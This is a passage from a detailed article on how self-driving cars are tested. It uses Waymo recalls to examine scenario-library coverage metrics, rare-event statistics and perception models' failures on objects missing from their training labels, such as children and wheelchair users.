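But the software can treat the two instructions differently. Following an outdated "stop" wastes a few seconds, while following an outdated "go" may send the car into crossing traffic. The sensible rule is therefore to keep a "stop" until the car detects the officer again or someone confirms that the officer has left, and to drop a "go" if the car loses sight of the officer before entering the junction. If Rivers' summary fits, the software here dropped a valid instruction too soon. But always remembering what was last seen is not a general solution either, because in Cruise's bus crash the software relied for too long on a prediction about something hidden.

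Waymo completed the update on 6 November, before it filed the recall. Claims Journal describes the update only as improving the response to manual commands, which could mean that the car retains an officer's last signal for longer, or something broader. Hogan adds that a person who waves the car through a red light may not be an officer, and that a real officer may direct the car onto a freeway. Freeways are now outside the ODD, so in the second case the car would have to either disobey the officer or leave its ODD.

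### Many dark signals at once

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic signals. According to eWeek, Waymo had to take its cars off the road because they could not operate without proper signals. eWeek covers this in one sentence and does not explain why the loss of signals stopped the cars from operating.

Dark traffic signals are familiar, and drivers are supposed to treat them as all-way stops. A designer could provide for this well and still misjudge how many signals can fail together. Signals share a power supply, so one fault at a substation can darken hundreds. Suppose a city has 1,200 signals, each dark 0.1 per cent of the time, for an average of 1.2 dark at any moment. If they failed independently, the chance of ten or more being dark at once would be less than one in a million.

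This matters if a car uses a shared resource whenever it meets a dark signal. Suppose that each car asks remote assistance to confirm what it sees, and that each question takes an agent 30 seconds. The roughly 70 agents whom Waymo has on duty could then answer 140 questions a minute. One dark signal would hardly add to their work. In a blackout, 800 cars that would each reach a new dark signal after two minutes of driving would generate up to 400 questions a minute. The agents can handle only 140, so a full cycle of driving and waiting takes

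800 / 140 ≈ 5.7 minutes

and each car spends about 3.7 of those minutes standing at a junction. The cars would block one another and everyone else, even if the software handled each signal correctly once it had an answer. Apart from the number of agents, these figures are invented, and eWeek's sentence would also fit a fleet that simply handled dark signals badly.

A test of one car at one dark junction could not expose this problem, because the untested assumption is that requests for help from across the fleet arrive more or less independently. Floods and large road closures also affect many cars at once, so the assumption could fail there too.

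### What an average of 82 per cent covers

Waymo has a strong safety record despite these problems. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, and found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Potter also cites a claimed 95 per cent reduction in serious crashes. The comparison is Waymo's own, but a difference that large over so many miles is hard to attribute to luck. It is a good reason to let the cars drive on city streets, as California continued to do.

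The figure says much less about freeways. An overall comparison is a weighted average of the comparisons for each type of road:

overall ratio = *f* × freeway ratio + (1 − *f*) × street ratio

Each ratio is Waymo's number of injury crashes divided by the number human drivers would have had over the same miles, and *f* is the share of those human crashes that would have happened on freeways. The overall ratio is 0.18. Suppose *f* is 3 per cent, which is a guess. If Waymo's cars were twice as likely as human drivers to injure someone on a freeway, the overall figure would still be 0.18 as long as the street ratio was

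(0.18 − 0.03 × 2) / 0.97 ≈ 0.12

An overall reduction of 82 per cent is therefore compatible with a reduction of 88 per cent on streets and a doubling on freeways. Nothing suggests that freeway driving is that bad, but we can't rule it out from the average while *f* is small, and *f* is always small for a condition that a company has only just added.

The dates also limit the comparison, because the analysis ended in June 2026 and includes the spring entries into closed lanes but none of the eleven in the autumn. Counting all of the entries would have barely changed the results, since Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them. A count of injury crashes does not distinguish a car that drives at speed past a road crew without hitting anyone from a car that stays in its lane.

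Eleven entries without a collision offer only limited reassurance. Even if nearly one entry in four led to a collision, a run of eleven without one would happen about 5 per cent of the time. Several of the entries were probably at the same closure, which makes the run even less informative. Hogan expects that the cars' ability to avoid obstacles would have limited the harm, and some of that ability surely carries over from streets to freeways. But a car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 60 m to stop from 65 mph, compared with 9 m from 25 mph, and the people working behind the cones expect no traffic to come through.

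Human drivers also enter closed lanes, some of them drunk or asleep. A fair comparison would use entries per closure encountered for both Waymo's cars and human drivers, but none of the accounts of these recalls includes either rate. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, so it can measure its own rate if it also counts closures where the specialist took over before the car reached the cones.

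## Scenario libraries and what their coverage figures leave out

Waymo would have to find and label every lane closure in its driving logs to learn how often its cars enter closed lanes. The builders of a scenario library do this for each kind of situation they want to test. They can then calculate coverage, the share of a defined set of situations that the tests have exercised. A library with 100 per cent coverage can still be incomplete, because people choose the set, and a situation they left out cannot lower the figure.

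The German research project PEGASUS aimed to develop a scenario library and a test method that the whole car industry could accept. It ran from January 2016 to June 2019 for the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy, according to the German Aerospace Center's web page *PEGASUS*. *VV-Methods*, a presentation on a successor project, lists 17 partners and gives the scope of PEGASUS as highways. The successor projects turned to city driving.

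The partners wanted an alternative to proving safety by mileage. In *Database Approach for the Sign-Off Process of Highly Automated Vehicles*, Pütz, Zlocki and colleagues cited estimates that such proof would take 240 million kilometres or more of test driving, which a developer would have to repeat after each functional change. At the rate Waymo reported early in 2026, its fleet covers 240 million kilometres in about nine months, but the company changes its software more often than that.

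### Six layers and three levels of detail

PEGASUS researchers described each traffic scene in six layers:

| Layer | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1 | The road's shape, lanes and markings |
| 2 | Barriers, signs and traffic lights |
| 3 | Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2, such as roadworks and cones |
| 4 | Movable objects and what they do |
| 5 | Weather and other environmental conditions |
| 6 | Digital information, such as map data and radio messages |

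The layers are useful for listing hazards, and a closed freeway lane clearly belongs in layer 3. But the project's catalogue of motorway scenarios started from layer 4. It covers a car travelling straight ahead at a steady speed and classifies collisions by which object, called the challenger, would hit the car, on which side, and from what starting position. It leaves out crashes that involve only one vehicle, such as running off the road. A car that drives between two cones into an empty lane has no challenger until it reaches a worker or a machine, so the catalogue has no basic scenario for most of what Waymo's cars did in the autumn of 2026.

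A scenario can also be more or less precise. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, proposed three levels. A functional scenario describes the situation in words that experts can discuss. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each one a range. A concrete scenario picks a single value from each range. Their example is a car following a truck on a motorway, shown here with invented values:

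| | Functional | Logical | Concrete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Two-lane motorway, in a curve | Lane width 3.5 to 3.75 m; radius 600 to 1,200 m | 3.6 m; 850 m |
| Truck | In the right-hand lane | 50 to 200 m along the lane | 120 m |
| Car | In the right-hand lane, following the truck | 0 to 100 m along the lane, and behind the truck | 40 m |

Engineers can add probabilities to the ranges in a logical scenario, and conditions that link them, such as "behind the truck". They can draw any number of concrete scenarios from one logical scenario. Only concrete scenarios can run as tests, and someone must first add the behaviour expected of the car. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) mentions a carmaker that specified logical scenarios for an automated lane keeping system, starting from the UN regulation.

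Translating words into parameters can introduce an assumption that nobody discusses. In this example, a single number gives a vehicle's position, its distance along the lane. The word "truck" can include a pickup towed at an angle with its trailing end in the next lane, but that number can't describe such a position. A team could approve the functional scenario, test every part of the logical one and still never test the situation that Waymo's cars encountered in Phoenix. The same mismatch can occur in an operational design domain (ODD), which engineers also write first in words and then in parameters. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, calls a mismatch between the two versions a major source of what ISO 21448 terms insufficiency of specification.

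### From recordings to a library

The PEGASUS database takes in recordings of test drives and ordinary traffic, accident data, simulator studies and situations experts have described. The recordings need not involve an automated car. Pütz and colleagues explain that each data owner first converts its material to a common format. Software then checks the format and adds derived signals such as the time to collision. For each moment, it calculates how likely the traffic is to match each scenario the partners have defined. It uses these likelihoods to cut out short snippets, which it groups into logical scenarios. For example, a hundred snippets of cars following trucks would show which gaps are common and which are rare. The partners derive their test specifications from such distributions.

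An event that matches none of the defined scenarios would score low on all of them, so the software would probably leave it in the raw data, but if the event resembled a defined scenario, it would get that scenario's label. Both outcomes are inferences from the design, since Pütz and colleagues report no such case. Experts can add what the software misses, but only if one of them has thought of it.

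Pütz and colleagues acknowledged that approval depends on verifying completeness, and that the database still needed methods for doing so. Zlocki (2019) later included a step called "generation of complete scenario space" in a diagram of the database.

### How many recordings are enough

Suppose that a certain kind of event appears in a share *p* of recordings, and that the recordings are independent. The chance that none of *n* recordings contains it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when

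*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

A team needs 29,956 recordings to be 95 per cent confident of having seen any one kind of event that occurs in at least one in 10,000 recordings (*p* = 0.0001). For an event ten times rarer, it needs 299,572.

The 95 per cent confidence applies to each kind of event separately. If there are ten kinds, each appearing in one recording in 10,000 (*p* = 0.0001), the chance of having seen them all is only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes about 5.3/*p* recordings, or 52,750.

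In 2019, Hauer and colleagues dealt with many categories at once by using the coupon collector's problem, the question of how many packets a child must buy to complete a set of picture cards. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*. The analyst takes the known categories with their observed frequencies and adds an imaginary one with a chosen low probability to stand for whatever the library may have missed. A computer draws categories at random until each has come up at least once, and repeats this many times. The required sample size is the number of draws that was enough in 95 per cent of the runs.

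With 15 known categories and a probability of 0.0001 for the imaginary one, Hauer and colleagues' simulation gave 29,996. This is close to the formula's 29,956 because the imaginary category was so much rarer than the others that it nearly always appeared last. Tripling the number of known categories to 45 raised the result only to 30,312.

Both calculations require someone to choose a probability for the missing event. The Good–Turing estimate does not. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. It puts the probability that the next recording belongs to a category nobody has seen yet at

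*N*₁ / *n*

where *N*₁ is the number of categories seen exactly once. If a library holds 30,000 recordings and 12 of its categories have a single example, the estimate is 12/30,000 = 0.0004. About one new recording in 2,500 should then be of a new kind. The reasoning is that each of those 12 categories was itself unseen until one recording turned it up, so a library still collecting many such firsts will probably collect more.

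All these methods treat recordings as independent samples of driving. But a hundred snippets from the same traffic jam provide far less information than a hundred independent recordings, just as several Waymo cars entering one closure provide little evidence about closures in general.

### More categories, less complete

Roßberg and colleagues applied Hauer's method to highD, a public set of drone recordings of German motorways. They cut it into three-second scenes with up to nine vehicles and recorded each vehicle's position and speed. A neural network then sorted the scenes into categories by similarity, so nobody had to define the categories by hand. The researchers trained three versions, which ended up using 64, 128 and 253 categories, and calculated how many scenes each would need for 95 per cent confidence:

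| Probability of the imaginary category | 64 categories | 128 categories | 253 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3,853 | 29,986 | 35,773 |
| 0.0001 | 29,544 | 35,549 | 39,144 |
| 0.00001 | 296,881 | 301,999 | 296,292 |

(The figures are approximate, because the researchers had to limit the number of simulated runs.)

The training set had 9,841 scenes. By the top row, that is more than twice the number required for a 64-category library but less than a third of the number required for a 128-category library. The required number probably jumps because sorting the same scenes more finely produced at least one category with a single scene. Such a category has a probability *p* of about 1/9,841, so 3/*p* is about 29,500.

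Hauer and colleagues had found that the number of categories hardly mattered, but their artificial data contained few rare ones. Roßberg and colleagues concluded that a developer who wants to declare a library complete after collecting little data has a reason to use few categories, at the risk of grouping unlike scenes together. They found no reliable way to determine the right number.

The researchers balanced the study's data so that left lane changes, right lane changes and staying in lane were about equally common. They are not equally common on a motorway, so a category's share of the data does not reflect its frequency in traffic. The network also assigns every scene to the nearest category, however far away that is. It would therefore put an entirely new kind of scene into an existing category, and the sample would look as complete as before.

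### New events under old labels

That last problem affects every figure in this section so far, whether a network or a person does the labelling. Suppose that a library has 30,000 recordings in 40 categories, each with at least 50 examples. Every category is present, none has a single example, and the Good–Turing estimate is zero. Now suppose that 12 of the recordings show odd things that the labelling scheme has no term for. One is a pickup towed at an angle, filed under "vehicle in the next lane". Another is a patrol car weaving across a freeway, filed under "slower vehicle ahead". The estimate depends on how finely somebody labels the same recordings:

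| Labelling scheme | Categories | Seen once | Good–Turing estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything is "traffic" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The library's 40 categories | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, plus a label for each odd event | 52 | 12 | 0.0004 |
| Every recording is its own category | 30,000 | 30,000 | 1 |

The middle two rows are both reasonable ways to run a library, but the top and bottom rows are absurd. A developer using the 40 categories could collect another million recordings, and the estimate would stay at zero as long as each new oddity resembled one of those categories.

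A published example comes from TNO, a Dutch research organisation, where de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, also used highD. They treated each of 109,986 vehicles in turn as if it were the car under test and extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, such as a vehicle cutting in. They added 18 tags for details such as "truck" or "rear left lane". Their tag-based coverage is

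coverage(*n*) = (1 / (*n* |*L*| |*C*|)) × Σ min(*n*, *N*(*L*, *C*))

where |*L*| is the number of tags, |*C*| the number of categories, and *N*(*L*, *C*) the number of scenarios that combine a given tag with a given category. The sum runs over all 180 pairs. The minimum stops a surplus in one pair from making up for a gap in another. With *n* = 10, a pair with 40,000 examples counts as 10, and so does a pair with 12.

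Coverage was 100 per cent at *n* = 10, and the scarcest pair had 12 examples. The measure works well for finding pairs that need more examples, such as when a developer wants 100 of each. But the only vehicle types among the tags were car and truck, and no tag described a load, a police signal or anything lying on the road.

De Gelder and colleagues also found that about 75 per cent of the recorded time fell within at least one scenario. In the remaining quarter, no other vehicle fitted any of the ten descriptions, or there was no other vehicle at all. The researchers pointed out that adding the category "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" would raise the figure to 100 per cent. This would require no new data. They also noted that two categories, "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", would cover all of the time but miss important information.

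### Measures that leave a remainder

The 75 per cent was in some ways the more useful result, because someone could examine the other 25 per cent. De Gelder and colleagues' count of covered vehicles is useful for the same reason. Coverage reached 100 per cent only for vehicles in the same lane and within 10 m ahead. It fell further out, partly because a vehicle two lanes away had no main role in any of the ten categories.

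In *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) measured how much city traffic falls outside a set of predefined patterns. They drew each scene as a graph, with road users as points and lines showing who is following, beside or facing whom. They defined 18 typical patterns by hand, such as a vehicle with another ahead and a third alongside, and searched for them in 17,000 real scenes from six American cities and 2,050 scenes from the CARLA simulator. The patterns accounted for 62 per cent of the road users. The other 38 per cent were in arrangements outside the 18 patterns, which may be harmless but are at least counted.

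Comparing the two sources revealed gaps in the simulation. A vehicle pulling out from behind another at a junction appeared in 8.2 per cent of the real scenes but 0.3 per cent of the simulated ones, so someone who tested only in that simulator would rarely see this manoeuvre. Such a comparison requires a large sample of real traffic, but nobody has to judge what a complete library would contain.

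Mühlenstädt and Bause also trained a network to place similar scenes close together, which removes the need for hand-made patterns. They altered speeds slightly, deleted a tenth of the graph's lines at random, and trained the network to treat the altered scene as the same as the original. This is standard practice, but it assumes that such differences are unimportant. The comparison is also limited to features that the graph contains. Their graph includes each road user's type, speed and lane changes but not the direction a vehicle is facing, though anyone using the method could add it.

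Automatic labelling lets researchers measure far more driving, but it does not widen the list of labels. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) uses 90,000 scenes from the fleet of Nuro, a Californian self-driving company. Its small model takes about seven seconds to decide which of 68 types of conflict a scene contains, while a human annotator needs 10 to 15 minutes. The model scored 0.80 on a scale where 1 means no errors, against 0.84 for the much larger model that trained it. The types come from an American study of human drivers, but the researchers left out that study's single-driver group, which includes forward impacts and would presumably cover a pole or a chain.

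Yildiz and colleagues' set-up does offer an easy way to look for new events. Other software selects scenes for labelling when something in the sensor data looks interesting, such as hard braking. A selected scene that gets a "no" for all 68 types is a good candidate for a missing category. The paper does not report how many such scenes there were.

### How companies decide that they have tested enough

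For *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners from nine companies in six countries, for about an hour each, and grouped their answers into themes. Scenario-based testing was widespread. The companies draw scenarios from regulations, expert knowledge, driving data and generators, and keep adding to their collections. But the interviewees reported no established method for deciding when coverage or realism is sufficient.

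They decide anyway, because they have a release date to meet. Some use coverage figures and mileage targets, and some rely on engineering experience where the figures are inconclusive. Time and budget also limit the testing. Two described a saturation rule, under which a system may progress once enough driving data has been collected and it still behaves as expected. Saturation is a sensible criterion, but it has the same weakness as the 40-category library, because a team that files new events under old labels will also see nothing new coming in.

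The sample is small, and the researchers recruited seven of the nine participants through existing contacts. But the result agrees with what Heyn and colleagues heard four years earlier, when their interviewees had no standard way to argue that an ODD was complete. If a widely accepted test of sufficiency existed, at least one of these people would probably have mentioned it.

### Pooled databases and crash records

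One remedy is to share scenario databases, most of which cover a single region or country and have their own format. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, describe a European project, SUNRISE, that built a "federation layer" for searching many databases at once. Its successor, SYNERGIES, is developing measures of how well the combined results represent and cover an ODD.

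Pooling libraries helps most with rare events. Ten libraries of 30,000 independent recordings each could together provide the 299,572 needed for an event with a probability of 0.00001, which none could provide alone. Pooling also adds local conditions that drivers in one country never see. But a search can find only what the databases have labelled. If one library labels both a broken-down lorry and a lorry making a delivery as "stationary vehicle", a search of the pool can't separate them. A European pool is also unlikely to contain many American school buses with their stop arms out.

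Crash reports are another source, which has the advantage of starting from what went wrong. Parashar and Fan (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, took 2,295 reports of crashes involving automated driving systems from NHTSA. They excluded those with redacted narratives, leaving 1,911. They then kept only the 235 crashes in which both parties were going straight, turning left or turning right, because the simulator could easily reproduce these movements.

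About nine in ten of the original crashes were excluded before testing began, and the exclusions were not random. Poles, chains and parking lot gates make none of the three movements, so collisions with them, like Waymo's, were presumably excluded too. Of the crashes that remained, 91 per cent were at intersections and nine were in work zones. Crash records also omit incidents without a collision, such as when Waymo's cars passed school buses or entered closed lanes.

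The researchers sorted the 235 crashes into 20 groups and had a language model write one test for each group. Seventeen of the tests fully matched their group's description. The tests exposed faults in the simple driving software, which often ran into the cones in work zones. But where a report lacked useful detail, the language model made up a plausible crash, and it rewrote other crashes to suit the simulator. Invented crashes are likely to be typical, so they probably lack the unexpected details that often make real reports valuable.

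### Generated scenes

Developers can also generate scenarios from an ontology, the list of what a system can represent. In Menzel and colleagues' scheme, a generator takes a functional scenario and swaps its terms for others in the vocabulary. "Two-lane" becomes "three-lane", or "in a curve" becomes "straight". With 4 road layouts, 3 road shapes, 5 vehicle types, 6 manoeuvres and 4 kinds of weather, it can produce

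4 × 3 × 5 × 6 × 4 = 1,440

scenarios. Many will be combinations that no expert would have written down, and some of those may be dangerous. A vocabulary with separate terms for sunshine and standing water would produce the flooded underpass on a dry afternoon. But the generator can only recombine what is on the list. If the list has no chain, none of the 1,440 scenarios has one, and neither would a million.

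Learned world models relax this limit because they can generate objects that nobody has added to an ontology. A world model is a neural network that learns from recordings how scenes look and change, and can then produce new ones. In February 2026, Waymo announced a world model built on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind. Because Genie 3 learned from a much wider range of video than any fleet records, Waymo's model can simulate things its cars have never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

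Someone still has to request a scene like the one with the elephant, or steer the model towards hazards in some other way. A designer who believes that tow trucks always pull their loads in line has no reason to request one that doesn't. Random sampling could produce such a scene, but the developer would still have to notice that it is new and decide what the car should have done. The interviewees in Song and colleagues' study expected world models to become more important in testing. They also pointed out that generated scenes can be unrealistic, and that realism is hard to judge in camera images and lidar data.

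Generated scenes also cannot replace recordings in the coverage calculations. These calculations depend on how often an event occurs on the road, whereas a generator's training and users determine how often it produces that event. If a world model shows an elephant in one scene out of fifty, a developer can learn how the car handles elephants but not how often they appear on real roads.

### Koopman's heavy tail

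All of these remedies add situations to a library, and a developer then fixes the failures that the new tests expose. Koopman argued in 2018 that this may not make a vehicle safe enough, because surprises on the road may be heavy-tailed. That is, a large share of them may come from a huge number of kinds, each so rare that a developer will probably never see it twice.

Two invented roads show the difference. On both, one recording in 1,000 contains a surprise:

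| | 10 kinds, each 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 kinds, each 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises in 30,000 recordings | About 30 | About 30 |
| Different kinds among them | 9 or 10 | About 30 |
| Rate after repairing every kind seen | 1 in 20,000 | Still about 1 in 1,000 |

The developer on the first road makes nine or ten repairs and removes, on average, 95 per cent of the problem, while the developer on the second makes three times as many repairs and removes 0.03 per cent. Another 30,000 recordings on the second road would reveal another 30 surprises, nearly all of them new.

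The argument is strongest if each repair covers only the kind of event that prompted it. If each of the 30 repairs on the second road instead covered 1,000 kinds, together they would remove about 30 per cent of the surprises. This is a reason to prefer a general repair, such as avoiding every solid object, over one that recognises utility poles. The tail a developer faces therefore depends partly on the design, and a system with general rules may have a much lighter tail than one that handles each object type separately.

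The Good–Turing estimate differs between the two roads. On the first, only one or two kinds of event will have appeared exactly once, which gives an estimate of about 1 in 20,000. On the second, about 30 kinds will have appeared exactly once, which gives 1 in 1,000. Both match the bottom row of the table. But the estimate works only if somebody recognises the 30 unusual recordings as 30 new kinds of event. If the labelling scheme puts them under "vehicle ahead" and "pedestrian crossing", no kind appears exactly once on either road, and the estimate is zero for both.

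## Training labels tested on objects they do not include

When a perception model has no label for an object, the planner may receive a wrong description of what is ahead, or none at all. This effect is more direct than that of a missing label in a scenario library, which leaves an unusual event uncounted. Researchers can measure how often perception models fail this way by testing them on objects that their training labels do not include.

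### A confident answer from weak evidence

Most classifiers finish with a calculation called softmax. The network gives every class on its list a score *z*, which can be any number, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

*pᵢ* = e^(*zᵢ*) / Σⱼ e^(*zⱼ*)

The probabilities always add up to 1. If the camera sees a horse and rider and the list has only the six classes of the first section's example, those six have to share all of the model's belief. With invented scores:

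| Class | Score for the horse and rider | Score for a real motorcycle | Probability in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorcycle | 2.0 | 9.0 | 0.90 |
| Bicycle | −1.0 | 6.0 | 0.045 |
| Pedestrian | −1.5 | 5.5 | 0.027 |
| Car | −2.0 | 5.0 | 0.016 |
| Truck | −3.0 | 4.0 | 0.006 |
| Bus | −3.0 | 4.0 | 0.006 |

Every score for the horse is 7 lower than the matching score for the motorcycle, so the evidence for all six classes is much weaker. But softmax depends only on the differences between scores, which are the same in both columns. The 90 per cent shows that "motorcycle" fits the horse far better than the other five classes do, but not whether it fits well.

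A detector has to find objects as well as name them, so it normally has a "background" option in addition to its object labels. If dogs appear in the training images but nobody has labelled them, they count as background, and the network learns to ignore them.

### The 1,500 scenes of CODA

Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *CODA*, tested detectors on 1,500 real road scenes containing objects they were likely to miss. Most of the scenes came from ONCE, a Chinese dataset of a million scenes, which the researchers searched in four steps:

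1. Software removed the road surface from the lidar data and grouped the remaining points into objects.
2. It discarded objects that an image model had labelled as background, such as buildings and vegetation.
3. It discarded objects that an ordinary detector recognised as a common class.
4. People inspected the remaining tenth of the scenes and kept 1,057.

The researchers picked the other 443 scenes by hand from German and Singaporean data. An object qualified if it blocked a possible path of the car, or was about to, and either belonged to no common class (pedestrian, cyclist, car, truck, tram or tricycle) or was an unusual example of one. More than 90 per cent of the 5,937 objects fell outside the common classes. Most of these were traffic cones and barriers, and the rest included dogs and pushchairs.

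The table gives average recall for three of the detectors. Average recall is the percentage of objects that a detector drew an accurate box around, averaged over increasingly strict definitions of "accurate".

| Detector and training data | On its own test data | All CODA objects | CODA objects of common classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet, BDD100K | 40.4 | 12.8 | 27.5 |
| Cascade R-CNN, SODA10M | 51.6 | 8.3 | 27.2 |
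| Cascade Swin, Waymo | 49.0 | 5.4 | 21.8 |

RetinaNet's 12.8 was the best result for any detector in the study. In the column for all objects, a box counted even if its label was wrong, so a dog labelled "pedestrian" would have been a success. The detectors therefore failed mainly by drawing no usable box, rather than by confidently mislabelling objects as in the softmax example.

The figure of 12.8 somewhat understates the detectors' performance. A car can brake for an object even if the box around it is loose, and when Li and colleagues required only 50 per cent overlap, RetinaNet's recall rose to 23.2. The third selection step also removed objects that an ordinary detector had already found, leaving those that similar detectors were most likely to miss. CODA is good evidence that such failures exist, but it can't be used to estimate how often they happen on the road.

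The background classes in the second step included fences and poles, so the software would probably have discarded a utility pole standing in an alley before anyone looked at it. The filter relied on a designer's assumption that poles stand beside the road, even though the researchers were using it to search for objects that designers overlook.

Detectors have improved a great deal since 2022. *CODE* (2026) describes one that found 86.0 per cent of the unknown objects in M-OWODB, a test on everyday photographs in which researchers withhold some classes from training. Three earlier methods found between 24.6 and 65.1 per cent. These figures are not comparable with CODA's, because the photographs are not road scenes and the two tests measure recall differently. *CODE* also warns that large pre-trained models may have seen common benchmark categories before, so an object missing from the label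 set may not be new to the model. Such earlier exposure would help a car detect the object, but it also makes the test easier than it appears.

### SegmentMeIfYouCan and the 19 classes of Cityscapes

SegmentMeIfYouCan, a benchmark from 2021, tests whether a model can mark the pixels that belong to unexpected objects. One part covers whole street scenes and another covers obstacles on the road. According to the survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), the objects in the street-scene part fall outside the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a widely used German dataset.

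On that part, *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an average precision of 92.83 out of 100. When the method is sensitive enough to catch 95 per cent of the unexpected pixels, it also flags 2.89 per cent of the ordinary ones, which is its false positive rate. In an image with two million ordinary pixels, that is about 58,000 false alarms, enough to fill a 240-by-240-pixel square. A car could not brake for every such patch. On the obstacle part, *SAFe* (2026) reports the best results so far.

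Softmax confidence is a poor warning of unknown objects on Fishyscapes, a related benchmark. The simplest detection method flags pixels where the highest class probability is low. *OoDDINO* (2025) reports that this method had an average precision of 40.34 and a false positive rate of 10.36 per cent on real images of small objects on the road. The paper's own method had an average precision of 93.12 and a false positive rate of 0.06 per cent, or about 1,200 pixels in every two million.

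Even these results depend on a label set, because "unexpected" here means "outside the Cityscapes classes". Those classes include pole, bus and person, so a pole in an alley, a school bus with its stop arm out and a person crossing mid-block would not count as anomalies. A model with a perfect score could still mishandle all three.

### Missing classes and narrow samples

A class is missing if the model has no output for it, and narrowly sampled if the output exists but the training examples are too similar. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) makes roughly this distinction between "semantic" corner cases, which involve new kinds of object, and "co-variate" ones, in which known kinds look different from the training data. Reading the label set is enough to find a missing class, but a narrow sample is harder to notice because the label is there. *Expecting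 the Unexpected* (2017) observed that most pedestrian datasets showed people in typical walking poses on pavements, so they included many pedestrians but few in danger.

Children belong to the class "pedestrian", and *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) had already found that detectors did worse on them. A larger study came from Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, a different team from CODA's. They labelled 19,524 adults and 591 children in four driving datasets and ran eight detectors on them. The miss rate is the percentage of people whom a detector failed to find:

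| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.12 | 26.57 |
| YOLOX | 12.64 | 42.47 |
| PRNet | 44.69 | 61.25 |
| Average of all eight | 23.75 | 43.89 |

Better detectors missed fewer children, but their miss rate for children was higher relative to their miss rate for adults. Cascade R-CNN missed children five times as often as adults, while PRNet missed them less than one and a half times as often. At night the average miss rate for children was 63.20 per cent, although the published percentages imply that this figure is based on only 71 children. Average differences by skin tone (0.44 percentage points) and gender (1.19 points) were much smaller, but at night the miss rate for women was 3.37 points higher than for men.

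Li and colleagues suggest that detectors do worse on children because children take up fewer pixels and detectors are generally worse at finding small objects. A shortage of examples may also be a cause, since children were about 3 per cent of the sample. A sharper camera would help with the size problem, and more pictures of children would help with the shortage.

Body position also affects detection. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. On average, the detectors missed 22.47 per cent of them. The miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people with their legs together than for people in mid-stride, and 6.3 points higher for people seen from the side than from behind. These differences remained when the researchers excluded small figures, so size does not explain them. A person seen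 from the side is often crossing the road, as Elaine Herzberg was in Tempe while the software kept changing its classification of her.

The same study suggests that counting examples is not enough to predict which positions detectors will miss. The detectors missed people with straight arms more often than people with bent elbows, even though straight arms were three times as common in the images. They also missed people seen from the side more often than people seen from the back, although side views were slightly more common. If the detectors' training sets had similar proportions, balancing them would not have removed these differences.

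Both problems can affect wheelchair users at once, because the person belongs to a class with few wheelchair users in it and the chair may have no class at all. For *X-World*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2021) collected 383 real images with 1,494 pedestrians, of whom 264 used wheelchairs. They reported average precision, which counts false alarms as well as missed people, so their figures are not miss rates. A model trained on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, scored 48.8 for other pedestrians and 22.5 for wheelchair users. The same kind of model trained on Cityscapes scored 35.7 and 4.5.

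When the researchers trained the COCO model further on simulated scenes, its score for wheelchair users rose from 8.9 to 31.3 in simulation but fell from 22.5 to 5.1 on the real images. Further training on real images raised the real-image score to 28.2. Even in simulation, a model trained to recognise wheelchair users scored 38.0 for users whose chair designs were in its training data and 26.0 for users with other designs.

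A new dataset can add a missing class but sample it narrowly. *PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026) notes that the main driving datasets do not separate people with mobility aids from other pedestrians. Its own dataset has more than 28,000 images and nine categories, including people who use wheelchairs, walkers and canes. But the people in the images were graduate students playing these roles, with three wheelchairs, in one car park on one day. DREDF (2022), an American disability rights organisation, mentions a woman who propels her wheelchair backwards with her feet, which a student using a wheelchair for the first time is unlikely to do.

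The same question applies to labels that distinguish types within a category. Earlier datasets recorded only that a wheelchair was present, so Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification in Accessible Automated Vehicle*, published 467 images with labels that distinguish manual from powered chairs. The models they tested did well on clear images and worse on heavily blurred ones.

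### Adding a class for unknown objects

In the softmax example, the designers could make a simple repair by adding a seventh class, "unknown", with a fixed score of 4. "Unknown" would then get a probability of 0.006 for the real motorcycle, which hardly matters, and 0.87 for the horse, whose best score was 2. The fixed score restores the information that softmax had discarded about how strong the evidence was overall.

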